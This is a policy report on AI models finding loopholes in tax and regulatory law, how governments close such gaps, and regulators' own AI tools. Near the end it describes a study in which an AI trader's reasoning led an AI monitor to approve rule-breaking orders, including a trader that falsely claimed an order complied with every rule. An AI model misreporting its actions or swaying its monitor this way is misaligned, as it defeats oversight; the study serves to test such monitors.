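By October 2026, language models were finding unrecorded flaws in real law. Ringe and Folkerts (2026), in *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, used them to search German regulations for provisions that may be void. The German constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it, and a rule that the cited provision doesn't cover has no legal force. They report a substantial number of vulnerabilities, none previously recorded as far as they know, but published only examples they considered fairly harmless.

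In one example, an amendment in July 2026 made the working papers of an expert council confidential. The council advises the German government on occupational diseases. The power to regulate it comes from subsection 1a of the relevant law, but the amendment cites only subsection 1. Someone who wanted the papers could argue that the confidentiality rule is therefore void. The government might reply that subsection 1a refers to regulations made under subsection 1, and a court would have to decide. If the government lost, it could presumably issue the rule again with the right citation.

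Models are well suited to finding missing citations, because this means comparing thousands of cross-references, which is tedious for people but takes little legal judgment. Missing citations are also less valuable to most companies than a gap in a tax code. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) treats the German findings as a demonstration of its argument and describes the work as "still in its early stages". The findings do show that today's models can find real defects that officials missed, which the 2025 tests left in doubt.

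### Turning law into code

Language models can make up or misread legal rules. Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have an ordinary program search those. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) did this in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* for a multinational that owns a patent and sells in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. They coded the relevant parts of each country's company and tax law, and added Bermuda as a tax haven. The program could set up a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it, and it explored tens of thousands of possible arrangements.

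They then ranked the company structures by profit after tax and costs. All the structures sold the same things in the same countries, so without tax loopholes their profits should have been nearly equal. Instead, profits fell in sharp steps, which meant that some structures gained purely from how they used the law. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions about 14 times as often as the next group, which suggested that the Netherlands was the source of the problem.

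A second program looked for what the most profitable structures had in common. It found the core of a known tax scheme, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which patent rights pass from a Bermuda-managed Irish company through a Dutch one. The program could hardly have found anything new, because the researchers had chosen which laws to code with this scheme in mind.

This method lets a lawyer see which provisions each result uses, because the result follows from written rules. Its weakness is the step of translating legal text into code. Fratrič and colleagues found that even the larger language models of the time were not good enough at this, so people had to do much of it. A single mistake can make a loophole appear where none exists or hide a real one. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) gives another reason to translate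 the law first. When GPT-4o was asked directly about an inconsistency in the US tax code, it found the problem with only one of three prompts.

Better translation would also help companies that want to stay just inside the law. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulated firms that learn from experience. When computers could read the rules easily, 41 percent of the firms settled just within the legal limit, compared with 37 percent when the rules were ambiguous. These figures depend on assumptions about how firms behave, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its effect on real companies.

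*Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) looks to a stricter technique called model checking, where the "model" is a formal description of a system, not a language model. Ordinary testing tries some of the things a program might do, while a model checker examines every state the description allows and reports any path to a forbidden one. Microsoft used model checking on device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers, to catch faults before they could crash people's computers.

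For tax, the forbidden state might be a profit that no country taxes. The checker would either list the steps that lead to that state or show that the coded rules allow no such path. A search like the one by Fratrič and colleagues can't rule out such a path, because it samples only some of the possibilities.

Someone still has to specify which outcomes count as forbidden. Governments leave some profits untaxed on purpose, for instance to encourage research, and a checker can't distinguish an incentive from a loophole without a precise statement of what the legislature wanted. Standards such as "reasonable" are even harder to specify, because courts decide what they mean case by case. The technique should therefore work best on arithmetic, definitions and cross-references, and worst on rules whose meaning depends on a judge.

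### From a candidate to a usable loophole

All these methods produce candidate loopholes, or arguments that certain steps would satisfy the wording of a law. A candidate is worth money only if it fits the company's circumstances, the company can carry it out, and a court accepts it if officials object.

Each of the 36 tax strategies depended on one to seven background facts. One strategy works only for a company that knows a foreign owner of an asset that has fallen in value. An AI model with access to a company's accounts and contracts could help a lot by quickly discarding the strategies that don't fit.

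Carrying out a strategy is harder to automate than finding one. The known strategies take between two and nine steps, and many need a partner. The apparently new strategy works only if other investors agree to take the taxable gain, and they will probably want something in return unless they pay little tax. The expert checked that it made basic commercial sense, but nobody is known to have tried it.

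The greatest uncertainty is how courts will rule. In US tax practice, a position can have a "reasonable basis" in the law without being correct. A taxpayer who discloses such a position may avoid penalties, but will still owe the tax if a judge disagrees. According to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, many strategies have a reasonable basis but would fail in court, and the people who use them hope that nobody checks. Ringe and Folkerts likewise write that courts stop most exploits through interpretation. A judge can read a clause in light of its purpose, so a plan that follows the text perfectly may still fail.

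Weak candidate loopholes can still do harm because, as with known schemes, one that would lose in court can be profitable on average if audits are rare. But a company needs some idea of the odds, and the 2025 models were poor at estimating them.

The cost of that weakness depends on how rare good candidates are. Suppose one model writes 1,000 candidates, a second model screens them, and a tax lawyer spends five hours on each one that passes, at $1,000 an hour. In the tax study, o3 accepted 35 of the 36 real strategies and a third of the broken ones. The top two rows of the table assume the same acceptance rates, and the last row assumes a much better screener.

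| Candidates that work | Broken candidates that pass the screen | Candidates the lawyer reads | Lawyer's cost per working strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 525 | $9,000 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1 in 3 | 340 | $175,000 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 20 | $10,000 |

The top row uses o1-preview's success rate when people had chosen the legal texts and the goals. A search through an entire tax code would probably produce far fewer good candidates, as in the lower rows. A large company might still pay $175,000 for a scheme that saved it millions. Writing candidates faster would not lower that cost, because the lawyer would have proportionally more to read, but a model that reliably rejected bad candidates would cut the cost by more than 90%.

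## How governments close loopholes and how long it takes

A company can keep benefiting from a loophole until a government closes it. An agency can close it by publishing a notice or a regulation, and a court can do so by rejecting the company's reading of the law. A legislature can change the law, sometimes after agreeing a treaty with other countries. These methods are listed roughly from fastest to slowest, although a legislature that acts quickly can close a loophole years before a court would.

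### Notices and rulings

An agency acts fastest when it only has to announce how it interprets existing law. Officials can do this without a vote or a comment period, once they notice a scheme and agree on a response. Five days after the president signed the 2017 cap on state and local tax deductions, the IRS warned that prepaying property tax would mostly not avoid the cap.

In September 2026 the IRS used the same power against a scheme for swapping one portfolio of shares for another without paying tax. Suppose an investor owns $10 million of shares that cost $2 million. Selling them would trigger tax on the $8 million gain. Instead, the investor exchanges them for shares in a new exchange-traded fund (ETF). Section 351 of the tax code generally leaves this step untaxed if the portfolio is diversified. A bank then contributes the shares the fund is meant to hold. Shortly afterwards, the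 fund gives the bank the investor's old shares in exchange for its stake, and another provision exempts the fund from tax on that exchange. The investor now holds a stake in a different portfolio and has paid no tax on the gain.

Each step of the plan fits the wording of the law, but the IRS ruled on the plan as a whole. It treated the fund as a go-between and taxed the investor as if they had traded directly with the bank. Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, thinks the government's position is strong on these stark facts but weaker in less extreme cases. A notice published with the ruling leaves open how to treat investors whose shares suit the fund's strategy and are likely to stay in it, so planners can adjust the timing and formal commitments of their deals to look more like theirs. A ruling is also only the IRS's opinion, and a court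 may disagree.

The IRS can go further and name a scheme as a "listed transaction". People involved must then report it or pay penalties. The IRS used to list schemes with a single announcement, called a notice. In 2021 the Supreme Court let a tax adviser challenge a reporting duty that the IRS had created without taking public comments, and lower courts then struck down several such notices. The IRS now lists schemes by regulation, which takes longer. *IRS Final Rules Identify Certain CRATs as 'Listed Transactions'* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a July 2026 listing of certain arrangements that claim to be charitable trusts. The IRS had proposed that listing more than two years earlier, in March 2024.

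### Regulations

The Treasury and the IRS issued 231 final tax regulations between January 2017 and March 2026, by GAO's count, or about 25 a year. Carrying out new tax laws leaves them limited capacity to close old loopholes. At least 79 of those regulations carried out the big tax laws of 2017 and 2022, and officials plan to propose another 30 to carry out the 2025 law.

The formal steps account for only part of the time it takes to issue a tax regulation. In GAO's sample of ten proposals, the public had a median of about two months to comment. White House review took a median of 34 days for proposed tax regulations and 21 days for final ones. With the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, these steps total just under five months. The rest of the time goes into choosing the project, drafting the text and answering comments. The plan for the year to June 2026 contained 105 regulation and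 guidance projects and set no deadlines for them.

When the matter is urgent, the IRS can issue a temporary regulation without first taking public comments. It must propose a permanent version at the same time, and the temporary one expires after three years. Officials can therefore close a loophole immediately and improve the rule later, but they need a good reason to skip the comments.

### Interpretation after Loper Bright

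Rulings and regulations both depend on an agency's power to interpret the law. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, so an agency can no longer close a gap with a reading that is merely reasonable.

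Courts also have less reason to respect an agency's interpretation of a law when it is new. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation deserves the most respect when the agency adopted it around the time the law passed and has held it since. An interpretation that closes a new loophole usually meets neither condition. If the FDA now declared that 6-methyl nicotine counts as "nicotine", it would have to persuade a judge who owed its view no deference.

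The IRS has already lost one large case because of the change. In October 2025 a federal appeals court applied the new standard and ruled for the manufacturer 3M in a dispute over royalties from a foreign subsidiary. Some experts GAO interviewed expected regulations on transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge each other, to be fairly safe because Congress had expressly given the IRS authority in that area. The 3M dispute was about transfer pricing, so express authority does not guarantee that a regulation will survive in court.

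Overall, agencies have not started losing much more often. One study described by GAO found that they won about 61 percent of 122 appeals after *Loper Bright*, while studies of the *Chevron* years found rates between 57 and 81 percent. The IRS won three of its five cases. But these figures cover only the rules that agencies chose to issue, not the fixes that officials never attempted. In October 2024 the IRS's chief lawyer told staff not to rely solely on ambiguity in the tax laws, which could lead them to attempt fewer fixes.

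In general, only a taxpayer harmed by a tax rule can challenge it in court, so a regulation that closes a loophole has many potential challengers, while almost no one can sue over one that opens a loophole. One of GAO's experts worried that this encourages the Treasury to write generous rules. One generous rule is a 2020 regulation on investment in poor areas, which let a taxpayer with a $1 million gain on one property and a $300,000 loss on another defer tax on the full $1 million. The proposed version would have allowed the taxpayer to defer tax on only $700,000.

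### Courts, legislatures and treaties

A court can close a loophole only when somebody brings it a case. The tax authority first has to find the scheme and reject the return, and the company then has to contest the decision. The 3M case, which concerned the company's 2006 taxes, took 19 years to reach the appeals court. But a judgment applies to the original transaction, so a company that loses owes the tax for every disputed year, with interest, whereas a new statute usually applies only from the day it takes effect.

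Legislatures can close any loophole outright, but they act mostly in response to political pressure. Congress changed the tobacco definition within weeks once its leaders had agreed to, but it has left carried interest alone for decades. Companies that already use a loophole can often negotiate extra time. Ireland legislated against the Double Irish in 2014, but companies already using it could continue until the end of 2020.

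Treaties take longest because each country has to agree to the text and then ratify it. Governments adopted a joint plan against profit shifting in 2013. The resulting treaty, which the United States has not signed, amends many existing tax treaties at once. It opened for signature at the end of 2016 and first affected taxes in 2019.

In 2021 the same group of governments also agreed on a measure that doesn't depend on finding each loophole, a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. The EU has applied it since 2024. Moving €100 million of profit from a country that taxes it at 25 percent to one that doesn't tax it used to save €25 million. With the minimum tax, it saves €10 million. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) notes that smaller differences between tax rates weaken the incentive for aggressive schemes. Any new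 route an AI model found for moving profit between two countries would therefore save its user less.

### Rules and standards

How often a government has to patch a law depends partly on whether it wrote the law as a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance what the law allows, often with a number or a list. A standard uses a term such as "reasonable" and leaves a court or an official to decide what it requires after somebody has acted. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because people need advice about what they mean and judges have to settle each dispute.

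Suppose a good rule costs $2 million to research and write, while a standard costs nothing to write but $20,000 in advice and court time each time it is applied. The rule is cheaper if the situation arises more than 100 times. Kaplow therefore recommends rules for common conduct and standards for rare conduct. Avoidance schemes have mostly been unusual, which is a reason to use standards against them. If AI gave thousands of firms a scheme of their own, applying the standard to each one could overwhelm the courts.

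Standards make it harder to find loopholes because meeting the wording of a law is no longer enough. A model can check by itself whether a product contains nicotine "derived from tobacco", but not whether a judge will think that an arrangement defeats the purpose of a statute. Each ruling may take years and cost a lot in legal fees. Trying more variations also helps less, because a judge who objects to a scheme's aim will probably object to most versions of it. By contrast, the patches in Liu and colleagues' simulation failed because many of them banned only the visible form of an exploit.

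US drug law already contains a standard that would fit the nicotine case. Chemists used to get around drug bans by changing a molecule slightly, so in 1986 Congress extended the bans to chemicals "substantially similar" to a banned drug if they were meant for people to consume. If the tobacco law had contained that phrase, Spree Bar's makers would have had to argue that 6-methyl nicotine differs substantially from nicotine. But chemists disagree about what counts as similar, and defendants can fairly complain that nobody could have told them in advance whether their chemical was banned.

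Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan questioned how long such an advantage lasts in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), which dealt mainly with creative accounting. Businesses want certainty, so they press for guidance, examples and precedents. As these accumulate, advisers treat them as a new set of rules and design schemes to fit them. McBarnet and Whelan also doubted that rules are as certain as they seem, since people have to interpret them too. The ETF ruling supports their view. Within days, according to Speck, the industry was testing which facts would take a deal outside it.

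### When the wording is not enough

An anti-avoidance rule is a standard that applies on top of the ordinary law, so an arrangement can fail under it even if it meets the wording of every other provision. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax statutes. Britain adopted one in 2013. To apply it, the tax authority must first ask an independent panel for its opinion, and it has to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action.

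US judges developed their own version, starting with *Gregory v. Helvering*. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in another firm. If it had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a new company, had the shares moved to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it, taking the shares herself. She then sold them and reported a capital gain, which the law taxed less. The statute exempted transfers made in a corporate reorganisation, and her steps met its definition of one.

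The first court to hear the case accepted the scheme because the taxpayer had followed a detailed statute exactly. An appeals court disagreed, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and had existed only to pass on the shares. Congress had already repealed the provision she used before the Supreme Court ruled.

This line of cases led to the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Relying on an adviser in good faith is no defence.

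A company whose AI found a scheme unasked might pass a test of purpose, but the requirement of a real economic change doesn't depend on anyone's intent. In the ETF ruling, the IRS also inferred the plan's purpose from its structure and didn't specify the investor's own motive. The plan failed even though two of the three parties had sound commercial reasons, since the bank's business includes trading the fund's shares and the fund needed to get rid of the investor's portfolio. If courts accept this reasoning, a company gains little by saying that its software suggested the scheme.

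### What uncertain tests cost

These doctrines also apply to companies that never intended to avoid tax. Two Supreme Court cases show how narrow the distinctions can be, since the money and property ended up in much the same hands in both. In *Court Holding* (1945), a company agreed to sell its building, then gave the building to its owners, who sold it to the same buyer. The Court taxed the company as the seller. In *Cumberland Public Service* (1950), the owners of another company negotiated the sale themselves before taking the assets and selling them, and the Court accepted that the company was not the seller.

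Advisers responded by having the owners do the negotiating. Speck criticises the IRS for relying on the first case without discussing the second, since later decisions made the principle's application depend closely on the facts. Companies with good lawyers can arrange those facts in their favour, but others may not learn of the distinction until they are in court.

The authorities try to limit the damage by promising restraint. In the September 2026 notice, the Treasury and the IRS said that any guidance would respect market expectations about long-established tax planning (Almazora, 2026, *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies*). Such promises reassure honest firms, but planners can also use them to judge roughly how far they can go.

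General doctrines of this kind are much stronger in tax than elsewhere. A tax authority that rejects a scheme can send a bill, whereas the FDA had to wait for Congress before it could treat nicotine made in a laboratory as a tobacco product. Courts also have good reason to read a rule narrowly when breaking it is a crime, because people should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison.

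### Making people report their schemes

A doctrine helps only if the authority knows about the scheme. Mandatory disclosure rules require taxpayers or advisers to report certain avoidance schemes. Tax Justice Network's *The unexploited silver bullet to tackle enablers* (2023) gives three reasons for such rules: officials learn where the law is unclear, they hear about schemes early enough to direct their audits, and some taxpayers decide against schemes they would have to report.

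The United States introduced the first such rule in 1984, for people who sold tax shelters, and extended it to taxpayers from 2000, as Michel recounts. Britain's version, the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS), dates from 2004. A promoter has to describe a scheme to the tax authority within days of offering it, which shows the authority how the scheme works. The promoter gets a reference number that clients put on their tax returns, so the authority also learns who is using the scheme.

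Governments can close a loophole very quickly when they learn of it early. In February 2012 the British Treasury announced legislation against two schemes that Barclays had disclosed to the tax authority, and made part of it retroactive. A company can't count on even a few months of profit from a loophole if the government is willing to change tax law retroactively, although most legislatures are reluctant to do so.

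The EU adopted its own rule, DAC6, in 2018. It requires advisers to report cross-border arrangements with certain features, called hallmarks, within 30 days, and the member states share the reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had recommended such rules in 2015, but few countries followed the recommendation before DAC6. Michel blames the OECD for presenting the rules as best practice instead of a binding minimum.

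In November 2026 the Tax Justice Network updated its Corporate Tax Haven Index, which ranks countries by how much room their laws leave for corporate tax abuse. Michel writes that the new data show a decline in mandatory reporting just as AI creates new challenges for tax transparency.

EU reporting could soon shrink further. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting DAC6 because businesses had complained that it produced many reports of little value. The EU's auditors had also found it complex and unevenly applied. Arthur Cox's *The recast directive on administrative cooperation* explains that the proposal would drop the generic hallmarks, which cover confidentiality conditions, fees that depend on the tax saved and standardised documents. In practice, multinationals under the global minimum tax would no longer have to report.

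Reports would also come later. The reporting period would rise from 30 to 90 days and start only when somebody puts the arrangement into effect, according to IBFD's *European Commission Adopts Tax Simplification Package*. If an adviser has a scheme ready for clients at the start of January and one first uses it at the start of September, the report would be due around the end of November, rather than the end of January under current rules. Member states could not easily require earlier reports themselves, because the proposal includes a clause against extra national reporting duties on similar data, according to PwC's *EC proposes a more proportionate approach to administrative cooperation and tax compliance*.

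Removing the generic hallmarks would take away the part of the rules most likely to catch new schemes, because the specific hallmarks describe types that officials already know. The Commission may still be right that the generic ones have caught little. The change is not certain, since all the member states have to agree, and Forvis Mazars' *EU tax simplification package unveiled* describes it as unlikely to take effect before 2027.

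### Schemes without an adviser

Governments created disclosure rules to deal with an industry that sold schemes to many clients. *The Expansion and Internationalization of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* notes that the duty to report typically falls on promoters and other intermediaries. A company that gets its scheme from a general-purpose model may have no intermediary. In the United States, an adviser to companies on a reportable scheme usually has to report it only if they earn at least $250,000 from it, with lower thresholds for listed transactions. A chatbot subscription costs far less, and nobody has established whether the developer would count as an adviser.

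If no adviser reports a scheme, most regimes, including DAC6, require the taxpayer to report it. DOTAS also covers schemes that a company devises in-house, although it exempts small and medium-sized businesses from part of this duty. The British hallmarks suit AI better than the European ones because some of them depend on whether a promoter would want to keep the scheme confidential or could charge a premium fee for it, so a scheme can qualify even if no promoter exists. However, a finance director who thinks the software has suggested ordinary tax planning is unlikely to check whether the hallmarks apply.

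Authorities can also require reports based on results. A US company has to disclose a loss of $10 million or more in a single year on an investment or other asset, with some exceptions. Another such duty, which the Tax Justice Network's index checks for, is to report uncertain tax positions, meaning those for which the company has set money aside in its accounts in case the authority rejects them. Both duties apply even if no adviser was involved, but they work mainly for large companies. A company that relies on a model's wrong assessment that its scheme is safe may also set nothing aside, and so have no uncertain position to report.

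Disclosure rules are therefore weakest for a small domestic firm that saves a modest sum with an idea from a chatbot. DAC6 doesn't apply because nothing crosses a border, the amounts are too small for most other disclosure duties, and the firm may not know that the scheme is unusual. One such firm hardly matters to a treasury, but if thousands use the same idea, the tax authority has to spot the pattern in their returns.

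### Closing times in dated cases

The drug-patent loophole shows why the starting date matters. Congress ended repeated 30-month delays for the same generic drug in 2003, 19 years after it passed the Hatch–Waxman Act. But a 2002 Federal Trade Commission study found that companies had used repeated delays mostly since 1998, about five years before Congress ended them. The study found eight drugs for which the extra delay ranged from 4 to 40 months.

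Export controls on chips can change faster, because US law exempts military and foreign affairs matters from notice and comment. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second. The next month Nvidia offered a 400-gigabyte version, the A800. The department dropped the data-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Chinese customers could order it by early 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Three months later, before anyone had found a way around that requirement, the government changed its mind and said it would grant the licences.

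The IRS's September 2026 notice also covered a strategy that nobody has yet stopped. The hedge fund manager AQR runs a fund called Delphi Plus, which uses derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, to produce losses that clients can deduct from their salaries. *AQR’s $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026) describes the trades the IRS questioned. In one, a fund pairs two currency contracts that move in opposite directions. Suppose one loses $100,000, which reduces income taxed at 37 percent, and the other gains $100,000, which is taxed at 20 percent. The client saves $17,000 even though the pair has earned nothing. AQR says it designs its strategies mainly to make investment returns.

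Bloomberg Tax's *Quant Giant AQR Cuts Income Tax Bills for Wealthy Clients* described the fund in November 2024, so AQR had been offering it for at least 22 months when the notice came. The notice asked for comments by 28 October and warned that later guidance could be retroactive, but it did not change any rules. Hedgeweek's *AQR’s tax-efficient hedge fund strategy faces US Treasury scrutiny* reports that the fund more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026 and introduced a share class with a higher fee. It also reports lawyers' warnings that new rules on derivatives could disrupt ordinary trading, which is a reason to move slowly.

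| Loophole | In use from | Patch | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid property tax | December 2017 | IRS announcement, December 2017 | Days |
| Nvidia's A800 chip | November 2022 | New export rule, October 2023 | 11 months |
| Synthetic nicotine | February 2021 | Statute in force, April 2022 | 14 months |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Early 2024 | Licence requirement, April 2025, relaxed in July | About 14 months |
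| Repeated drug-patent delays | Mostly from 1998 | Statute, December 2003 | About 5 years |
| ETF portfolio swaps | 2021 at the earliest | IRS ruling, September 2026, untested in court | Under 6 years |
| Delphi Plus | November 2024 at the latest | None by late November 2026 | 2 years so far |

The ETF figure is an upper limit. Almazora cites a count of more than 100 funds that investors had started with their own shares since 2021, worth over $20 billion at launch, but some were the conventional kind that the IRS left alone. The table also over-represents loopholes that became famous. Loopholes that officials never notice have no closing time, and including carried interest would make any average closing time much longer.

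In most of these cases, the formal procedure took up little of the delay. Officials spent most of the time noticing the problem, deciding whether it was a problem and finding the will to act. Treasury officials first warned about the ETF swaps in July 2026 and the IRS ruled against them two months later, but investors may have been using them for more than five years by then. Congress needed only weeks to pass the nicotine amendment and bring it into force, although a law review article had explained in 2018 how to close the gap.

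*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book by Gary Marchant and colleagues, attributes the pacing problem partly to laws that assume a static world and partly to institutions that have become slower at updating those laws. These cases suggest that shorter comment periods would do little to speed up the institutions. An agency would gain more from learning about schemes sooner. Software can help with that, but it can't make a government want to close a loophole, as the H20 decision showed.

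## How regulators use AI themselves

Tax authorities have used software tools for years, mainly to choose whom to audit. Software that helps officials notice loopholes sooner would build on these tools. Researchers have also proposed searching bills for loopholes before they pass, and US agencies have begun using language models to draft rules.

### Choosing whom to audit

A tax authority can audit only a small share of returns, so it looks for those most likely to be wrong. At the IRS, AI software typically produces a risk score or a recommendation from tax returns or reports of suspected fraud. An official then decides whether to investigate.

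GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 on the agency's first list in August 2022. That first list was incomplete. The IRS had started 42 of the 126 before June 2022, so the actual number roughly tripled. In June 2025, the agency was still developing 77 of the 126 (61 percent). Of the 43 uses aimed at compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation.

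By the time of that count, the agency had already lost many of the people who did this work. Between January and May 2025, its research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The IRS later rehired some people but moved many of its AI staff to other work. A separate team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. GAO found that the IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed and that nobody managed AI investments across the agency. Two units had each built a tool to look for audit issues on the same tax form. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

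Losing auditors also makes the software worse. Models learn to spot suspicious returns from the results of past audits, so fewer audits mean less training data, which matters most when a new tax law changes how people behave. One official said the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because there might be nobody left to do the audits. The *AI Tax Integrity Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress, would require the IRS to run a pilot program that uses AI to find inaccurate returns, but it would do little about the shortage of people to act on the findings.

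France's tax authority has used AI on a simpler problem, finding swimming pools that homeowners hadn't declared. A pool raises a home's property tax. Software identified pools in aerial photographs and compared them with the property records. By August 2022 it had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools, worth about €10 million in tax, in nine of the country's departments.

Lawful avoidance is much harder to detect than an undeclared pool. A company using a new scheme may report every payment accurately, so the dispute is over how the law applies to those payments. A model trained on past audits would also have no examples of the scheme. It could still detect hundreds of firms suddenly claiming the same unusual deduction, as would happen if a scheme spread through chatbots. Outsiders can't tell whether the IRS looks for such patterns, because 65 of its 126 AI uses are either too sensitive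 to publish or exempt as research.

### What Britain's £10 billion includes

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, credits AI and "advanced analytics" with protecting and recovering £10 billion of tax in the year to March 2026. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) defines this as tax from compliance work "directly enabled" by these tools. The figure therefore covers older statistical methods as well as language models. The "protected" part presumably means losses HMRC prevented, such as a fraudulent refund it refused to pay.

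HMRC doesn't break the £10 billion down further, but it does give categories for its total compliance yield of £50.2 billion, the revenue it estimates it would have lost without its efforts. That total includes estimated revenue from improvements in taxpayers' behaviour after past checks and from new laws against loopholes. If the £10 billion is part of the total, as the wording suggests, AI and analytics played a role in about a fifth of it.

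HMRC might also have collected some of the "enabled" money without AI. If software picks cases that bring in £10 million, and inspectors working by hand would have picked cases worth £7 million, the software has added £3 million, but HMRC could count all £10 million. The report contains no estimate of what inspectors would have found by themselves.

In December 2025 an official at HMRC, the UK tax authority, said that AI brings in £8 billion or more a year, in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually* (2025). A large part of that probably comes from Connect, a system HMRC introduced in 2010 that checks tax records against data from banks, card companies, the company and land registers, and social media (Crowe's *HMRC's AI ambitions*). Investigations based on Connect brought in about £4.6 billion in 2024–25, according to HMRC's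 response to a law firm's freedom of information request (Pinsent Masons' *HMRC finds value in 'big data' after bringing in extra £4.6billion*). The two figures may use different definitions, but they suggest that much of the gain comes from technology older than language models.

HMRC's newer tools help staff once a case is open. They search large sets of documents for key facts, and HMRC is testing an assistant that summarises cases. Quinn Emanuel's *HMRC's New AI Tax Tool* describes a £175 million contract with the British company Quantexa to link HMRC's scattered records with outside data and reveal hidden networks of companies. HMRC still has much to improve. In March 2025 it rated six of its ten main risks "red", including its use of information and its capacity and capability, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs Overview 2024-25* (2025).

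Unlike the IRS, HMRC is hiring. It added more than 1,600 compliance officers in 2025–26 and plans to add 5,500 by 2030. Its compliance work returned £22 for every £1 spent on compliance staff, so the extra officers should pay for themselves even if their work returns much less.

### Watching for market manipulation

Financial regulators search trading records for manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current language models detect manipulation in a simulated market. A model saw one marked trade or order, with up to four records on each side, and had to decide whether the marked one was part of a manipulation. The test had 900 cases covering five kinds of manipulation, and half of the marked trades or orders were part of one.

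Some account names gave clues to the account's role, so the researchers ran the test again with neutral names. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of manipulative records caught with the share of alerts that were correct, and is high only when both are. The last two columns of the table come from the test with neutral names.

| Detector | F1, revealing names (%) | F1, neutral names (%) | Manipulation caught (%) | Alerts that were correct (%) |
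|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6 | 60.6 | 70.9 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6 | 62.4 | 76.7 | 61.6 |
| Claude Fable | 83.5 | 70.0 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 59.5 |
| Fixed rules | – | 70.0 | 72.2 | 79.7 |
| Statistical classifier | – | 89.2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

The models scored 8 to 18 points lower on the same trades when the accounts had neutral names. The lower scores are a better guide to how the models would perform in real supervision, because manipulators don't give their accounts names that reveal what they are doing.

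All four models also did much worse than a simple statistical classifier that used 17 numbers calculated from the same records. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from 900 labelled examples and the models had seen none. Its training examples and the test cases also came from the same templates, whereas a real manipulator can invent something new. Still, a regulator with a file of past cases might do better with a simple classifier than with the most advanced language model.

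False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a real market, where manipulation is rare. If 1,000 of a million trades were manipulative, then at the rates in the table, Claude Fable would catch about 750 and wrongly flag about 250,000 honest trades. The classifier would catch about 900 and wrongly flag about 96,000. Ordinary trades may be easier to recognize as honest than those in the test, some of which were next to a manipulation, but investigators would still need a way to narrow down the flagged trades.

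Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI trader's explanation could mislead an AI monitor. The monitors reviewed the trader's orders, half of which broke the simulation's trading rules or exceeded what the account could cover. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 invalid orders when it saw only the order, the rules and the state of the account. When it also saw the trader's reasoning, it approved 19. Instructing it to explicitly check each order reduced that number to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect from either change.

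The explanations could be plainly wrong. In one case the AI trader wrote that the price had risen 15.4 percent, "far exceeding" the 10 percent daily limit, then tried to sell at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule. Companies already send regulators explanations with their filings, and AI will make polished ones easy to produce. A regulator that uses a model to review filings should therefore have the model check the transaction before it reads the company's explanation.

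### Searching bills for loopholes

The tools described so far look for problems after a law is in force. In *Shelter Check* (2022), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a model that would read the tax law and list the avoidance strategies it allows, so that Congress or the Treasury could block them before anyone used them. The model could also check a bill against existing law to find new strategies the bill would create. They warned that the result could be a "huge, silent hit to the treasury" if large law or accounting firms built the tool first.

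Holzenberger argued in Route Fifty's *AI project targets hidden tax shelters* (2023) that the tool would be useful even if it were worse than a tax lawyer, because no group of people could read all the legislation at once. Two of the 36 strategies in the team's later study, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, exploit flaws in the wording of the 2017 US tax act, which are the kind of flaws the tool might catch.

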